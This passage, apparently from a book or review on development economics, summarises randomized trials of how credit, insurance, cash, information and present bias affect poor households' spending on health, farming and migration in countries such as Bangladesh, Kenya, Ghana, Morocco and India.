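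A trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, measured how much more people will pay when they can spread the cost. Guiteras, Levine and colleagues (2013), in *Credit Constraints, Present Bias and Investment in Health*, offered a ceramic water filter costing about $28 to 400 households in the city's slums. They asked each household for the most it would pay under each of several payment plans, then randomly drew the plan and the price. A household bought the filter at the drawn price if its bid was at least that high, and otherwise could not buy it. Honest bidding was best because a bid could not change the price. A household that bid too low risked missing a price it was willing to pay, and one that bid too high risked having to pay more than it wanted to.

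The median household would pay $9.30 at once, $17 over six months, or $20 over twelve. At full price, 12 percent of households would buy with a single payment, and up to 45 percent would buy if they could choose the plan that suited them best. At half price, the figures were 27 and 71 percent.

Someone who will pay at most $9.30 today, or $17 in seven equal monthly instalments starting today, is treating money as if each month's delay cut its value by about 21 percent. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at an ordinary interest rate would not bid this way, so Guiteras and colleagues infer that many households either could not borrow or could borrow only at very high rates.

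To find out whether households were also impatient, the researchers offered layaway plans, in which a household puts the same instalments into a locked box and gets the filter only after the last one. An impatient household should like this much less than a loan, since it has to pay before it gets the benefit. Yet nearly every household bid the same amount for both. This suggests that the households were patient but lacked cash, which leaves a puzzle, because a patient household that can save should gain little from stretching its payments over twelve months instead of three. A $15 filter paid off in 90 days costs 17 cents a day, less than 2 percent of the income of a family that earns $10 a day.

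Guiteras and colleagues suggest that people may discount money heavily and clean water hardly at all. A simpler explanation may be that the surveyors asked for bids as a monthly payment. If a woman decided she could spare $2 a month and paid little attention to the plan's other terms, she would bid $6 for a three-month plan and $24 for a twelve-month plan, and she would bid the same for a loan as for layaway. The bids would then reflect how people budget much more than their patience or access to credit.

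### Credit that few people used until someone helped them

*Happiness on Tap* (Devoto, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a much larger purchase. In Tangier, Morocco, 845 low-income households lived close to the water mains but had no tap at home, because they could not afford the connection fee of $540 to $1,340. The water company began offering interest-free loans, which families would repay over three to seven years at $15 a month.

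All 845 households could apply. A lottery decided which would get a visit from a team that explained the loan and removed most of the paperwork. The team photographed documents in people's homes, obtained official approval for many families at once, and brought a company employee to the door to collect the down payment. Six months later, 69 percent of the households chosen for a visit had bought a connection, compared with 10 percent of the others.

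The 69 percent shows that most families would borrow around $1,000 for a tap, although they had not bought one when they had to pay up front. But every household had access to the loan, so the 59-point difference measures the effect of the visit. Only a tenth of families took the loan when they had to find out about it and apply by themselves. A year later this share had risen to 27 percent, partly by word of mouth. Households with a visited neighbour within 20 metres were 18 points more likely to have bought a connection than similar households without such a neighbour.

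The new connections saved families time, since those who relied on public taps had spent over seven hours a week fetching water, and families also quarrelled less with neighbours. They were not paying for better health, because the public taps already gave them free, clean water, and children in newly connected homes had no less diarrhoea than before. The trial is good evidence that poor households will borrow for something they clearly want, but it does not show that they would borrow for prevention.

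### A stove that would pay for itself in weeks

Unlike any of these trials, Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, varied credit and knowledge separately, using an improved charcoal stove in Nairobi, Kenya. People cook on the $40 stove exactly as they do on an ordinary one, but its insulation reduces heat loss. Users reported fewer respiratory symptoms, though the researchers could not confirm this with medical tests.

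The stove's main benefit was saving money, so its return is unusually easy to measure. Berkouwer and Dean set each household's price by lottery, so chance partly decided who got a stove. Owning one cut charcoal spending by $2.28 a week, or 39 percent, and the weight of ash that households collected fell by almost the same proportion. Over two years, the stove saved $237. Yet without a loan, the average household was willing to pay only $12, which the stove would save in less than six weeks.

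About 1,000 households took part, and all of them learned a month in advance that they would have a chance to buy. At the sale, some had to pay almost at once, while others could pay over three months at 1.16 percent interest a month.

| | No loan | Three-month loan |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount households would pay | $12 | $25 |
| Would buy at $30 | 6.9% | 34.2% |
| Would buy at $40 | 0.6% | 6.9% |

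A second lottery chose households for an exercise about the savings. These households answered text messages about their charcoal spending every three days for a month. Then they wrote down how much the stove would save them in each week of the coming year and what they would do with the money, and had five minutes to think it over. The exercise had no detectable effect on what they would pay for the stove, and the results rule out an increase of more than about $1.70.

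The exercise probably failed because people already knew the stove was a good deal. Nearly all of them had heard of it, and households that had not done the exercise expected it to save them about $89 in the first year. That was less than the true saving of about $119, but seven times what they were willing to pay for the stove. The Dominican boys in Jensen's trial had made a much larger mistake than these Kenyan cooks. They had underestimated the wage gain from secondary school by three quarters, so learning the truth could change their decision.

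Being unable to borrow explains only part of the $13. Berkouwer and Dean showed some households their loan payments next to the savings while they were bidding. This reduced the effect of the loan by about $4, or a third, so some borrowers had apparently been overlooking future costs.

Others may not have intended to pay. On average, borrowers repaid 72 percent of what they owed, and 13 percent of borrowers repaid less than a tenth. The researchers' only sanction was to take back the stove, and they usually couldn't find the borrower. The most pessimistic calculation assumes that households never meant to pay any of the money they left unpaid, and it finds that the loan raised what people would pay by only $4.52. That calculation is too pessimistic, since many borrowers paid several instalments before they stopped, which would make little sense if they had planned to default. Despite the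 defaults, the amount researchers collected per household, including households that did not buy, more than doubled from $3.56 to $7.51.

The median household also had $30 in savings, so many could have paid more than $12 that day. They may have been keeping the money for emergencies, or it may have been tied up in a savings group. Fewer than a quarter could have borrowed the full price of the stove, and the largest mobile lender charged 7.5 percent for a one-month loan. With so little savings and credit, a family might reasonably refuse to spend everything it had saved, even on a stove that would soon save it more than the purchase price. Impatience could also lead a family to refuse, and a loan would help in that case too.

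Credit suits a stove that pays for itself so quickly, because the savings can cover the instalments. The money a bed net saves is much harder to see, since nobody knows which bouts of malaria it prevented.

### Small sums of cash, and somewhere safe to keep them

A gift of cash relieves a shortage of money without the risk of default that comes with a loan. In a trial of 999 households in western Kenya, families received vouchers for children's rubber shoes, which protect against hookworm, a parasite that enters through the feet. The shoes normally cost about 85 shillings ($1.13), and 17 percent of children had a pair. Each family also received a random amount of cash, from nothing to 200 shillings.

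According to J-PAL's *Influences on Investments in Preventative Health Products in Kenya*, each extra 100 shillings a family received made it 22 percentage points more likely to buy the shoes. The average payment was only about 4 percent of a week's income, which is hardly enough to make anyone feel richer, so it must have mattered mainly because it gave families cash available to spend.

Lowering the price raised purchases more than giving families cash did. With the vouchers, 93 percent of families bought at 5 shillings and 42 percent at 65, a fall of 0.85 percentage points for each shilling. An extra shilling of cash raised purchases by only 0.22 points, so a shilling off the price was about four times as effective. The two would have had the same effect if families had failed to buy only when they had less cash than the shoes cost. Some families may have spent the cash on something else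 before they reached the shop, and others probably did not think the shoes were worth 65 shillings.

The voucher may also have prompted families to spend the cash on shoes. Dupas and Miguel point out that families had just heard an offer for a health product, and that larger transfers without such a prompt have had mixed results. In Kenya, fairly large cash grants did not improve the height or weight of children under five. A programme in six countries that gave very poor families livestock or other assets, along with training, raised incomes but barely changed physical health. Neither study recorded whether families bought more nets or water filters, so both are weak evidence about preventive spending.

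One cash programme, in Malawi, did have a large effect on health. It made regular payments to adolescent girls, in some areas only if they attended school. After 18 months, 1.2 percent of the girls who had been in school at the start had HIV, compared with 3.0 percent in areas without payments. The girls also reported having sex less often. Larger payments worked no better than smaller ones, which would be surprising if the girls had been buying protection they could not otherwise afford. The money may instead have changed which relationships they needed or wanted.

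If families are short of cash only at certain moments, they should be able to save a little each week. Dupas and Robinson (2013, *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*) tested what stops them in another Kenyan trial. Giving people a safe place to keep money raised their savings for health by 66 percent. They received no extra income or loan, so they could already have saved more if they had been able to hold on to their money.

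Setting the money aside for health alone helped only when it was for emergencies or when friends and relatives often asked the saver for help. A saver who gets many such requests may have nothing left of a dollar kept at home by the end of the week, and she can more easily refuse to share money that she can truthfully say is for medicine. Saving and lending in groups had very large effects. These results weaken the argument that a patient household would save up for a good investment, because saving at home can be difficult even for a patient person. They also help explain why households in Dhaka would pay so much more through a locked box than in a single payment.

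### Which facts change what people do?

General health advice has a poor record. *Keeping the Doctor Away* (Meredith, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) reports the Kenyan shoe trial and smaller trials in Guatemala, India and Uganda. In Kenya, half of the families heard a short talk on how worms spread and how to avoid them. The talk raised scores by 24 percentage points on a quiz where the average was 37 percent, but did not affect how many families bought shoes. In the other three countries, talks changed demand in only one of six combinations of country and product. The exception was soap in India, where people decided on the spot whether to buy and may have felt they should please the person who had just advised them.

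Another Kenyan programme taught schoolchildren to wash their hands, wear shoes and keep out of infected water. A year later, they were no cleaner and no more likely to wear shoes than other pupils.

More specific facts have had much larger effects. Pascaline Dupas compared two ways of teaching Kenyan teenagers about HIV. In some schools, teachers received training in the national curriculum, which told pupils to abstain from sex. Pupils learned more about the disease, but girls were just as likely to have children. In 71 other schools, a visitor explained that older men were much more likely to be infected than teenage boys. Teenage pregnancy fell by 28 percent, because fewer girls had relationships with men at least five years older. Pregnancy measures exposure to HIV only indirectly, but it is more reliable than teenagers' own reports of their sex lives.

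In Bangladesh, where arsenic contaminates many wells, researchers tested households' wells and told them the results. Of the households that learned their well was unsafe, 60 percent switched to another, compared with 8 percent over the same period in areas where nobody had received results.

Both messages helped people choose between options they already had. A girl who learns the infection rates of different age groups can tell which partners are most dangerous, while a warning that sex is dangerous does little to help her choose. Similarly, a family told only that arsenic is harmful still doesn't know whether to walk to the next well. But more detail isn't always better. In another trial in Bangladesh, adding the message that any reduction in arsenic is worthwhile, even if the new well is still above the safety limit, didn't lead more people to switch wells and may have led fewer to.

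The money and effort a change requires may matter as much as the content of the message. Changing wells takes some extra walking, and choosing a younger boyfriend takes no money, but the families who heard about worms had to buy shoes. The successful messages were both more specific and easier to act on, so comparing them with the failures cannot show which difference was responsible. Personal information can fail too. Parents who received report cards on their children's weight learned whether a child was overweight, but neither the parents' behaviour nor the children's weight changed much. Changing what a family eats every day is much harder than using another well.

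How information reaches people also matters. In Bihar, India, just under 10 percent of households used a new salt with added iron to help prevent anaemia. A leaflet delivered to homes had no apparent effect, but a 26-minute comedy shown during the intervals of a popular film raised use by 5.5 percentage points. Paying shopkeepers more for each packet worked about as well, though they do not seem to have persuaded anyone of the benefits and instead told customers that they had no other salt.

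### Why information and subsidies can work together

Suppose a mother thinks glasses for her son are worth $5, and a lesson about eyesight convinces her that they are worth $9. At $15, she won't buy them with or without the lesson. At $7, she buys them only if she has had the lesson. At $3, she buys them either way, though the lesson may still persuade her to make him wear them.

In a study in China, many primary school pupils needed glasses, but only about 15 percent of them had a pair. A film, cartoon leaflets and talks for parents and teachers had no effect where families had to buy the glasses, but raised the share of pupils who wore them by 17 percentage points where the glasses were free.

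Information can also change how people interpret a discount. In Zambia, sellers offered households an unfamiliar water treatment alongside a well-known brand. Without information about quality, some people seem to have taken a low price as a sign of a poor product. After sellers explained that the two products were equally effective, more people chose the new one when it was cheaper, and fewer did when it was more expensive. The message helped people choose between brands, but total purchases of water treatment did not rise significantly.

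A subsidy can provide information by letting people try a product. A year after the Kenyan voucher experiment, researchers offered every household another net at $2.30. Households that had faced lower prices the first time were more willing to pay, which suggests that using a net had taught them its value. Free trials have had less consistent effects. Guiteras and colleagues describe a Ugandan experiment in which a free trial, payment by instalments and the right to return the product together raised purchases of an efficient stove from 5 to 45 percent. The free trial alone and instalments alone each produced about half of that increase. In their own experiment in Dhaka, two weeks' free use of the water filter did not clearly raise demand.

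### When is it sensible to refuse?

Some of the benefits of prevention go to other people. A child who takes a deworming pill stops spreading worms to classmates and neighbours. Suppose the pill brings $10 of benefits, $3 of which go to the child, while the fee and side effects cost the family $4. A parent who considers only her own family will refuse the pill, although everyone together would be $6 better off if she accepted it. A subsidy of more than $1 would change her mind, but better information or a loan would not, because her family would still lose $1 by accepting.

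Dupas and Miguel think this may have happened in Kenya in 2001, when some schools began charging for the pills they had been giving out free. In those schools, 18 percent of children took the pills, compared with 75 percent where they stayed free. Parents of children with worse infections were no more likely to pay. The pills give about one child in ten an upset stomach, and the researchers who ran the trial calculated that the private return might even be negative. Parents also had to pay before the day of treatment, so some may have doubted that the pills would arrive.

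Later evidence suggests that families who refused the pills lost more than was first apparent. Ten years after treatment, men who had received the pills as boys worked 17 percent more hours a week, and women were 25 percent more likely to have attended secondary school. If the estimate of private benefits that Kremer and colleagues cite is correct, the pills were worth far more to a family than the fee. But parents in 2001 could not have known this, because nobody had yet followed the children into adulthood. They may have made a sensible decision on the evidence they had and still underinvested.

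Bed nets also protect neighbours, by reducing the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. In the Kenyan voucher trial, families whose neighbours had cheap or free nets were at first more likely to buy one, probably because they saw that the nets worked. Once nets were common, families with many such neighbours became less likely to buy another, as one would expect if their risk had fallen.

People may also care less about a health benefit than researchers do. Even when chlorine was free, only about 60 percent of Kenyan households in one trial took it, perhaps because it can leave a taste in the water. In another Kenyan trial, researchers sealed 100 natural springs against contamination, which reduced diarrhoea among children by a quarter. The cleaner water was free, but some families had to walk further to reach it. The researchers used the distance families were willing to walk to estimate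 that a household valued the improvement at only $2.96 a year. This estimate depends on assumptions about the value of an hour of walking and which trips were for drinking water, so it may well be too low. Lack of cash or credit could not have stopped these families from using the cleaner water, but they might have underestimated the danger of dirty water or disliked the walk.

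## Does risk keep people from making profitable investments?

An investment that pays well on average can be a bad bet for a poor family if it fails when the family has little else to live on. A drought that kills a farmer's crop also kills his neighbours' crops, so he loses money when nobody nearby is hiring and he can't easily earn it back.

Suppose a family can send someone to look for work in a city, with an even chance of success. Success gives each family member 550 taka (about $8) more to spend that month. Failure costs each of them 250 taka in bus fare and lost wages, so the average gain is 150 taka. Each person needs 250 taka a month to survive. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of what people have above that minimum, a family with 1,000 taka per person should make the trip and a family with 700 should narrowly refuse. A family with 500 should refuse even at odds of 99 to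 1 in its favour, because failure would leave it with nothing above the minimum. In *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014) chose these gains, losses and survival minimum to match poor households in northern Bangladesh.

The family with 500 taka is not making a mistake, so it is not strictly underinvesting. It would still be better off with insurance, which would make the trip worthwhile. The clearest tests of this idea come from farming and migration, where researchers can insure people or pay for a first attempt and see the results within months.

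### Insurance and cash in northern Ghana

*Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (Karlan, Osei and colleagues, 2014) compared the effects of cash and rainfall insurance on maize farmers. Fertiliser seemed an excellent investment in the region. In trials on farmers' own plots, spending an extra $60 an acre had produced $215 more in crops, yet the median farmer used no chemicals. When the researchers asked why, farmers most often said they lacked money.

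In 2009, a lottery divided 502 households into four groups. One group received about $420 in cash per farm, timed to arrive when the farmer planned to spend it. Another received free insurance that paid up to about $145 an acre, roughly the value of a lost harvest. A third received both, and the fourth received neither. Payouts depended on the number of wet or dry days at a local rain gauge, so a farmer could not collect by neglecting his fields.

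If farmers lack cash, a grant should raise investment. Insurance should slightly reduce investment, because it pays nothing at planting time and the promise of money later gives farmers a reason to spend more on living expenses now. If farmers can find the money but fear drought, insurance should raise investment and a grant should have little effect.

In 2010, the researchers added more households, gave cash to a new group and sold insurance at prices set by lottery. The table combines both years and compares each group with farmers who had neither cash nor insurance. Those farmers spent an average of $2,058, including the value of family labour.

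| Difference per farm | Insurance only | Cash only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on the farm | +$266 | +$2* | +$338 |
| Spending on fertiliser and other chemicals | +$38 | +$56 | +$104 |
| Acres cultivated | +1.0 | +0.1* | +1.3 |
| Value of the harvest | +$104* | +$65* | +$234 |

*Not statistically significant.

The cash estimate is too imprecise for the gap between $266 and $2 to be strong evidence against a credit constraint. The true effect of cash could be anything from a fall of about $290 to a rise of about $290, a range that includes the estimated effect of insurance. Better evidence is that insured farmers prepared and planted more land even though they received no payment before planting, so they must have been able to raise the money. Some insured farmers received a payout in July 2009 and may have spent it on their farms, but by then they had already decided how much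 land to plant.

Farmers who received only cash finished the season with $606 more in livestock and grain than farmers who received nothing. They seem to have kept much of the grant in a form they could sell in a bad year. Insured farmers took more risks. They planted a larger share of their land with maize, which needs rain, and did less work outside farming.

It is less clear that the extra investment was profitable. Insured farmers spent $266 more and harvested crops worth $104 more. Most of a farm's cost is family labour, which is hard to value, but even excluding it they spent about $168 more. These estimates are imprecise and cover only two years of weather. Karlan and colleagues calculate that insurance raised the value of the harvest by $344 when rainfall was at the top of its usual range and lowered it by $127 when rainfall was at the bottom. The trial is therefore good evidence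 that risk holds back investment, but weak evidence that farmers had been forgoing profitable investments.

Credit may still matter even though farmers responded strongly to insurance. A farmer who could borrow after a drought and repay over several good years would have little need for insurance. As Karlan and colleagues point out, the strong response implies that farmers expected to have trouble borrowing or drawing on savings in a bad year.

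Elsewhere, a shortage of cash at planting or soon after can be the main obstacle. Mobarak, Vernot and Kharel (2026), in *Remittance Frictions and Seasonal Poverty*, offered interest-free loans of about $90 to poor households in rural Nepal during the hungry months before the 2019 rice harvest. Many of these families had a member working in India who would bring his earnings home by hand at harvest time, but they needed the money four months sooner. Borrowers spent more on fertiliser, worked more on their own land and harvested more rice, and 98 percent repaid. A loan due after the harvest offers little protection if the harvest fails, so reduced fear of risk is unlikely to explain why borrowers invested more. The trial did not test insurance, however, so risk may have been holding them back as well.

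### Why do farmers who fear drought buy so little insurance?

If risk deters farmers so much, they should be eager to buy insurance. In Ghana, 40 to 50 percent of farmers bought it at a price equal to its average payout, and fewer did at higher prices. Lack of trust was part of the problem. Farmers who had bought insurance and received no payout were 17 to 18 percentage points less likely to buy it the next year than farmers who had not been insured, even though insurance that works properly pays nothing in most years.

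The timing of payment may matter even more. Casaburi and Willis (2018), in *Time versus State in Insurance*, studied Kenyan farmers who grew sugarcane under contract for a company. Only 5 percent bought crop insurance when they had to pay the premium in advance, compared with 72 percent when the company deducted the same premium from their earnings at harvest. Cutting the advance premium by 30 percent made almost no difference to how many bought insurance.

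Insurance is supposed to move money from good years to bad ones. A premium due in advance also moves money from today to the harvest, so buying insurance becomes an investment that a lack of cash or present bias can block. Suppose a policy costs 100 and has a one in five chance of paying 500, so its average payout equals its price. A farmer who has to borrow the premium at 30 percent until harvest pays 130. A present-biased farmer with a β of 0.7 who has to cut her spending today values the average payout at only 70. If the premium is due at harvest instead, the first farmer needs no loan and the second discounts the premium and the payout equally, so only the protection against a bad year affects either decision.

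Casaburi and Willis also offered some farmers a choice between free insurance and its price in cash. More of them chose insurance when they would receive either one a month later, as present bias would predict, though a farmer who was short of money only during that month would choose the same way. Paying at harvest protects farmers from an insurer that takes their money and disappears, so cash shortages and present bias cannot explain the whole rise in take-up from 5 to 72 percent. Low demand for ordinary insurance is therefore poor evidence that farmers do not mind risk.

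### Paying for a first trip in Bangladesh

In the Rangpur region of Bangladesh, poor families go hungry almost every year between planting and harvest, when there is little work. Some send a member to a city to pull a rickshaw or work on a building site, but most do not. In 2008, Bryan and colleagues selected 1,900 households in 100 villages. The households owned little land and had missed meals the year before. The researchers used a lottery to assign villages to different offers.

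| Offer | Households that sent a migrant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| Information about jobs and wages in four places | 35.9% |
| Information and $8.50 in cash if someone migrated | 59.0% |
| Information and an $8.50 interest-free loan if someone migrated | 56.8% |

Families who sent a migrant because of the offer consumed about a third more than they otherwise would have. Bryan and colleagues estimate that these families gained 2,840 taka over two months from trips costing 1,038 taka. A year later, with no further payment, migration was still 9 percentage points higher in villages that had received cash or loans, and in 2011 it was 7 points higher.

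Bryan and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a household's first trip is a gamble, because the household can learn whether migration will work for it only by going. About half of migrants can find an employer who trusts them, perhaps the owner of a rickshaw garage, and the rest come home with nothing. A household that succeeds can repeat the trip every year, while one that fails loses the cost of a single trip. The loan worked about as well as cash because lenders were unlikely to pursue a destitute family whose trip had failed, and about 20 percent of borrowers did not repay.

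In this model, missing information and risk are the same obstacle, because a household that does not know its own return has to gamble to find out. Information about average wages and the chance of finding work did not make households more likely to migrate, although Jensen's statement about average earnings did change what some Dominican boys did. A household's own trip in 2008 made it much more likely to migrate in 2009, but its friends' trips had no detectable effect. Among households that had received an offer in 2008 and sent a migrant in 2011, 60 percent said the migrant had gone back to the same employer.

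One trip can resolve this kind of risk permanently, whereas a Ghanaian farmer faces possible drought, and needs insurance, every year. That makes the first trip worth more than its immediate return. In the opening example, the first trip gains 150 taka on average. If a successful migrant can repeat it in three more seasons, success is worth 2,200 taka and failure still costs 250, so the average gain rises to 975. A household that ignores later seasons therefore misses most of the first trip's value.

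Knowing how to find work elsewhere may also protect families when things go wrong at home. Meghir, Mobarak and colleagues (2019), in *Migration and Informal Insurance*, found that subsidising migration in Bangladesh improved risk sharing among households.

A second round of offers in 2011 gave some direct support to the risk explanation. One offer was a loan that borrowers would not have to repay in full if heavy rain in the city of Bogra made work scarce. It raised migration by 14 percentage points, compared with 16 for an ordinary loan that also required a trip. The insured loan had a larger effect on households with a history of going to Bogra, who had the most to gain from the insurance, but chance could explain the difference. A loan with no requirement to migrate raised migration by about 10 points. Bryan and colleagues take this smaller effect as evidence that lack of bus fare was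 not the only thing keeping households from migrating, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that loans with and without the requirement had different effects.

The larger problem is that risk does not explain why so many households had never made the trip. Luck alone often raised their incomes by the price of a bus ticket, and they held an average of 745 taka in cash, more than the 600 taka that Bryan and colleagues offered. In simulations where households can save and look ahead, most soon make the trip. If households had faced the same choice for ten years, even a model with a risk aversion of 20 would predict fewer households that had never gone than there actually were. Someone that cautious would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing 4 percent of what she has above the survival minimum, however much she might win. The model fits much better if households neither save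 nor think beyond the current season. Bryan and colleagues suggest that households may find it hard to save or may be present-biased, but they had no data to decide between these and other explanations.

### What happened when the programme grew?

The charity Evidence Action turned the loans into a programme called No Lean Season, which expanded to more than 150,000 households a year in 2017 and 2018. In a preliminary draft of *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) report that the offer raised migration by at most 12 percentage points in 2018 and by less in 2017. It had no effect in districts outside the earlier trials.

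Mitchell and colleagues mainly blame the way loan officers chose whom to approach. The officers' employer judged them by the number of loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those who already planned to migrate. Only slightly more than half of the households that should have received an offer in 2018 remembered one, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember. Competition for jobs does not seem to have been the problem, since migration rose slightly in untreated villages near treated ones.

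This explanation is plausible for the original districts. If only about half of households heard of the loan, an effect of 22 points would shrink to about 12 even without favouritism. It is less convincing for the new districts, where the households looked similar and the effect disappeared. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* lists four trials of such payments, of which two raised migration and two did not. Evidence Action closed the programme. Its *Exited Programs* cites the disappointing 2017 results and the cost of rebuilding after it ended its relationship with its local partner, which it says faced allegations of attempted bribery. The expansion mostly tested delivery, so it does not refute the idea that risk keeps families at home, but it does mean that the large effect in 2008 may not apply to other poor regions.

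### Does risk keep students out of school?

Evidence on schooling is much weaker because it comes from surveys. In *Education Choices and Returns to Schooling*, Attanasio and Kaufmann (2014) used survey answers from young Mexicans and their mothers about the range of earnings they expected at each level of education and the chance of having a job. These answers measure both perceived risk and perceived return, and both were related to whether the young people continued their education.

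Nobody randomly changed how risky school looked to these students, so other differences between them could explain their decisions. A teenager who expects to struggle to find work may also have worse grades, less confidence or a poorer family. Students may give answers that justify a decision they have already made. The earlier version of Kaufmann's study of college in Mexico found that perceived risk could not explain why so few poor students enrolled.

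It is unclear whether risk discourages investment or encourages it. If secondary school raises a worker's chance of having a job from 80 to 90 percent, a family that fears unemployment has more reason to pay for it. But in Ghana, many secondary graduates spent years waiting for government jobs, which a family without savings might reasonably fear.

A student cannot resolve the uncertainty with a short trial either, whereas a migrant learns within weeks whether he can find work in Dhaka. A year of secondary school may show whether a student can pass the exams, but it reveals little about wages at age 35. Families also cannot buy insurance against a disappointing career.

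Student loans come closest to such insurance. One of the two Chilean loans capped repayments as a share of income, so it provided cash and also protected graduates who earned little. Some of the rise in enrolment may therefore have come from lower risk, but access to money probably mattered more, because enrolment also rose where only the other loan was available. A better test would use a lottery to assign students either a loan with fixed repayments or one with the same average repayment but linked to later income, because only the income-linked loan would protect students whose education did not pay off.

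## How much is left for present bias to explain?

The main evidence for present bias in health is that very small obstacles and rewards change what people do. Kremer (2011), in the magazine Boston Review, gives examples from Kenya. Families were willing to walk only about three and a half extra minutes, round trip, to collect water from a protected spring. Fewer than 10 percent of households treated their water when they had to buy chlorine, but most did once free dispensers were installed at the water source. A free school uniform, worth about $6, raised young children's attendance by 6.4 percentage points.

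Kremer and Glennerster (2011), in *Improving Health in Developing Countries*, list present bias, lack of cash and limited attention among the causes of low demand for prevention. According to Dupas and Miguel's summary of their argument, present bias explains these responses, whereas a standard model has to assume the unlikely coincidence that very many people are almost indifferent.

### Lentils and fertiliser

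In Udaipur, India, only 2 percent of children aged one to two had received all the basic vaccinations, although public clinics offered them for free. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues randomly divided villages into three groups.

| Villages | Children fully immunised |
|---|---|
| No new service | 6% |
| Reliable, well-advertised vaccination camps | 18% |
| The same camps, with a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of plates on completion | 39% |

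Camps that opened on schedule tripled the immunization rate, so unreliable clinics were part of the problem. Banerjee and colleagues think giving parents lentils at each visit worked because it turned a small inconvenience on the day into a small gain, so parents no longer had a reason to put the visit off.

A reward may change behavior less when it comes much later. In Malawi, small payments raised the share of people who collected their HIV test results from 35 to 78 percent. In another trial there, a promise of up to about $16 for staying HIV-negative for a year had no effect. The difference fits present bias, but changing one's sex life for a year is also much harder than collecting a test result.

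Fertiliser gives better evidence on timing. Kremer and colleagues cite an average return of just over 50 percent in Kenya, where few farmers used it. Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson offered farmers free delivery if they bought fertiliser just after the harvest, well before they needed it. This small, brief discount raised use about as much as a much larger one later in the season. They argue that farmers intend to buy later but overestimate how patient they will be and have spent the money by planting time, and that the deadline gets them to buy while they still have it.

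Other explanations account for low fertiliser use better than they account for this response. Some farmers may have land where fertiliser is unprofitable. Others may be loss-averse, meaning a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. Suppose $2 of fertiliser has an even chance of adding $6 to the harvest or nothing. The average profit is $1, but a farmer who gives losses 2.5 times the weight of gains values the gamble at minus 50 cents and refuses it. Neither explanation is a reason to expect a small saving at harvest to work as well as a large one later.

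Lack of cash at planting time could explain the difference, but a patient farmer who expected to run short could have bought fertiliser at harvest without the offer. He might still have hesitated, because fertiliser is hard to turn back into cash in an emergency.

### Dupas and Miguel's reply

Dupas and Miguel accept the theory but doubt that the health trials support it. They find that demand rarely collapses when the price rises just above zero. This is a good objection to the idea that any fee, however small, puts people off, but a weaker one to present bias, which can lower demand at every price without causing a sudden drop just above zero.

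Someone who puts off small chores should redeem a voucher just before it expires, but most Kenyan families with a voucher for a free bed net collected the net at once. Four other voucher studies also reported no rush near the deadline. This is strong evidence that people did not put off the trip to the shop much. It is weaker evidence about chores with no quick reward, because a family can sleep under a new net the same night.

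Another Kenyan trial suggests that small inconveniences matter less than Kremer and Glennerster thought. Some households received a year's supply of free chlorine at home, while others had to redeem a coupon at a shop every month. The two groups used chlorine equally often.

When families had to pay for nets, however, they often did not buy them as planned. Interviewers asked some voucher holders whether they would buy a net, when they would have the money, and whether they would promise to buy it. Over 92 percent said they would buy one, but except at low prices, most families did not, and the promise had no effect on how many did. Dupas and Miguel suggest that families underestimated how long it would take to save the money. People who did not foresee their own present bias would make the same mistake, though some families may have said yes just to be polite.

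Dupas and Miguel are most persuasive on the vaccination trial. Without lentils, 78 percent of parents brought their child for the first injection and 75 percent for the second. Most of the parents who stayed in the programme because of the lentils would otherwise have stopped after the third of five visits. If parents had kept dropping out at the same rate as between the first two visits, about 67 percent would have finished the course, but no more than a quarter did. The journey and the wait were much the same each time, so something else must have changed.

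Parents may not have understood why later doses mattered, and the reward may have led them to think that finishing was important. Present bias may still have contributed, because a parent who expects little from the last injection needs only a small reason to stay at home. But the trial cannot show how much of the lentils' effect came from offsetting present bias.

### Patients who paid for visits and did not go

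Demand for a commitment device is more direct evidence of present bias, since a person with no self-control problem gains nothing by restricting her own choices. In Chennai, India, Frank Schilbach offered rickshaw drivers who drank heavily either a guaranteed 150 rupees or 90 rupees plus another 30 if they passed a breath test. More than a third chose the second option, which paid at most 120 rupees.

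Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-control and demand for preventive health*, tested commitment in the care of high blood pressure, which is easy to ignore because it usually causes no everyday symptoms. Doctors recommend a check every two months. The researchers recruited about 1,700 people who had the condition or were at high risk of it in four villages in Punjab, India. A visiting doctor charged 30 rupees (about 60 cents) a visit.

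Under a fixed contract, patients paid 135 rupees in advance for three visits and got 15 back at each visit. Under a flexible contract, they prepaid the 90 rupees in fees and chose how much to add as a returnable deposit. A lottery determined which contract each patient could sign and who paid half price.

| Offer | Signed a contract | Made at least one visit in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, no contract | – | 8.9% |
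| Full price, fixed contract | 14% | 9.5% |
| Full price, flexible contract | 14% | 9.9% |
| Half price, no contract | – | 14.5% |
| Half price, either contract | 26% (fixed), 39% (flexible) | 13.7% |

The contracts had no detectable effect on visits or health. Depending on the contract, between 62 and 77 percent of the people who paid never made a visit. Lack of cash cannot explain this, because they had already paid. Forgetting probably doesn't explain it either, since a reminder at home two weeks before the contracts ended made no difference.

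Bai and colleagues explain the pattern with partial naivety: people know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. They estimate an average β of 0.365, while people expected theirs to be 0.795. Suppose a visit brings health benefits worth 500 rupees and costs 380 in time and trouble, plus the 30-rupee fee. A patient planning ahead wants to go. She expects that on the day the benefits will feel worth only 398 rupees, less than the 410 the visit costs, so she signs the fixed contract. Under the contract she has already paid the fee and will collect 15 rupees if she goes, which lowers the cost on the day to 365, so she expects to go. On the day, the benefits feel worth only 183 rupees, and she stays at home.

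Someone who fully understood her present bias would have chosen a deposit large enough to make her go, or refused to sign, and someone unaware of it would have had no reason to sign at full price. The people who signed at full price and never went are therefore good evidence of partial naivety, although some may have signed to please health workers they knew. Those who signed at half price are weaker evidence, because they may only have wanted the discount.

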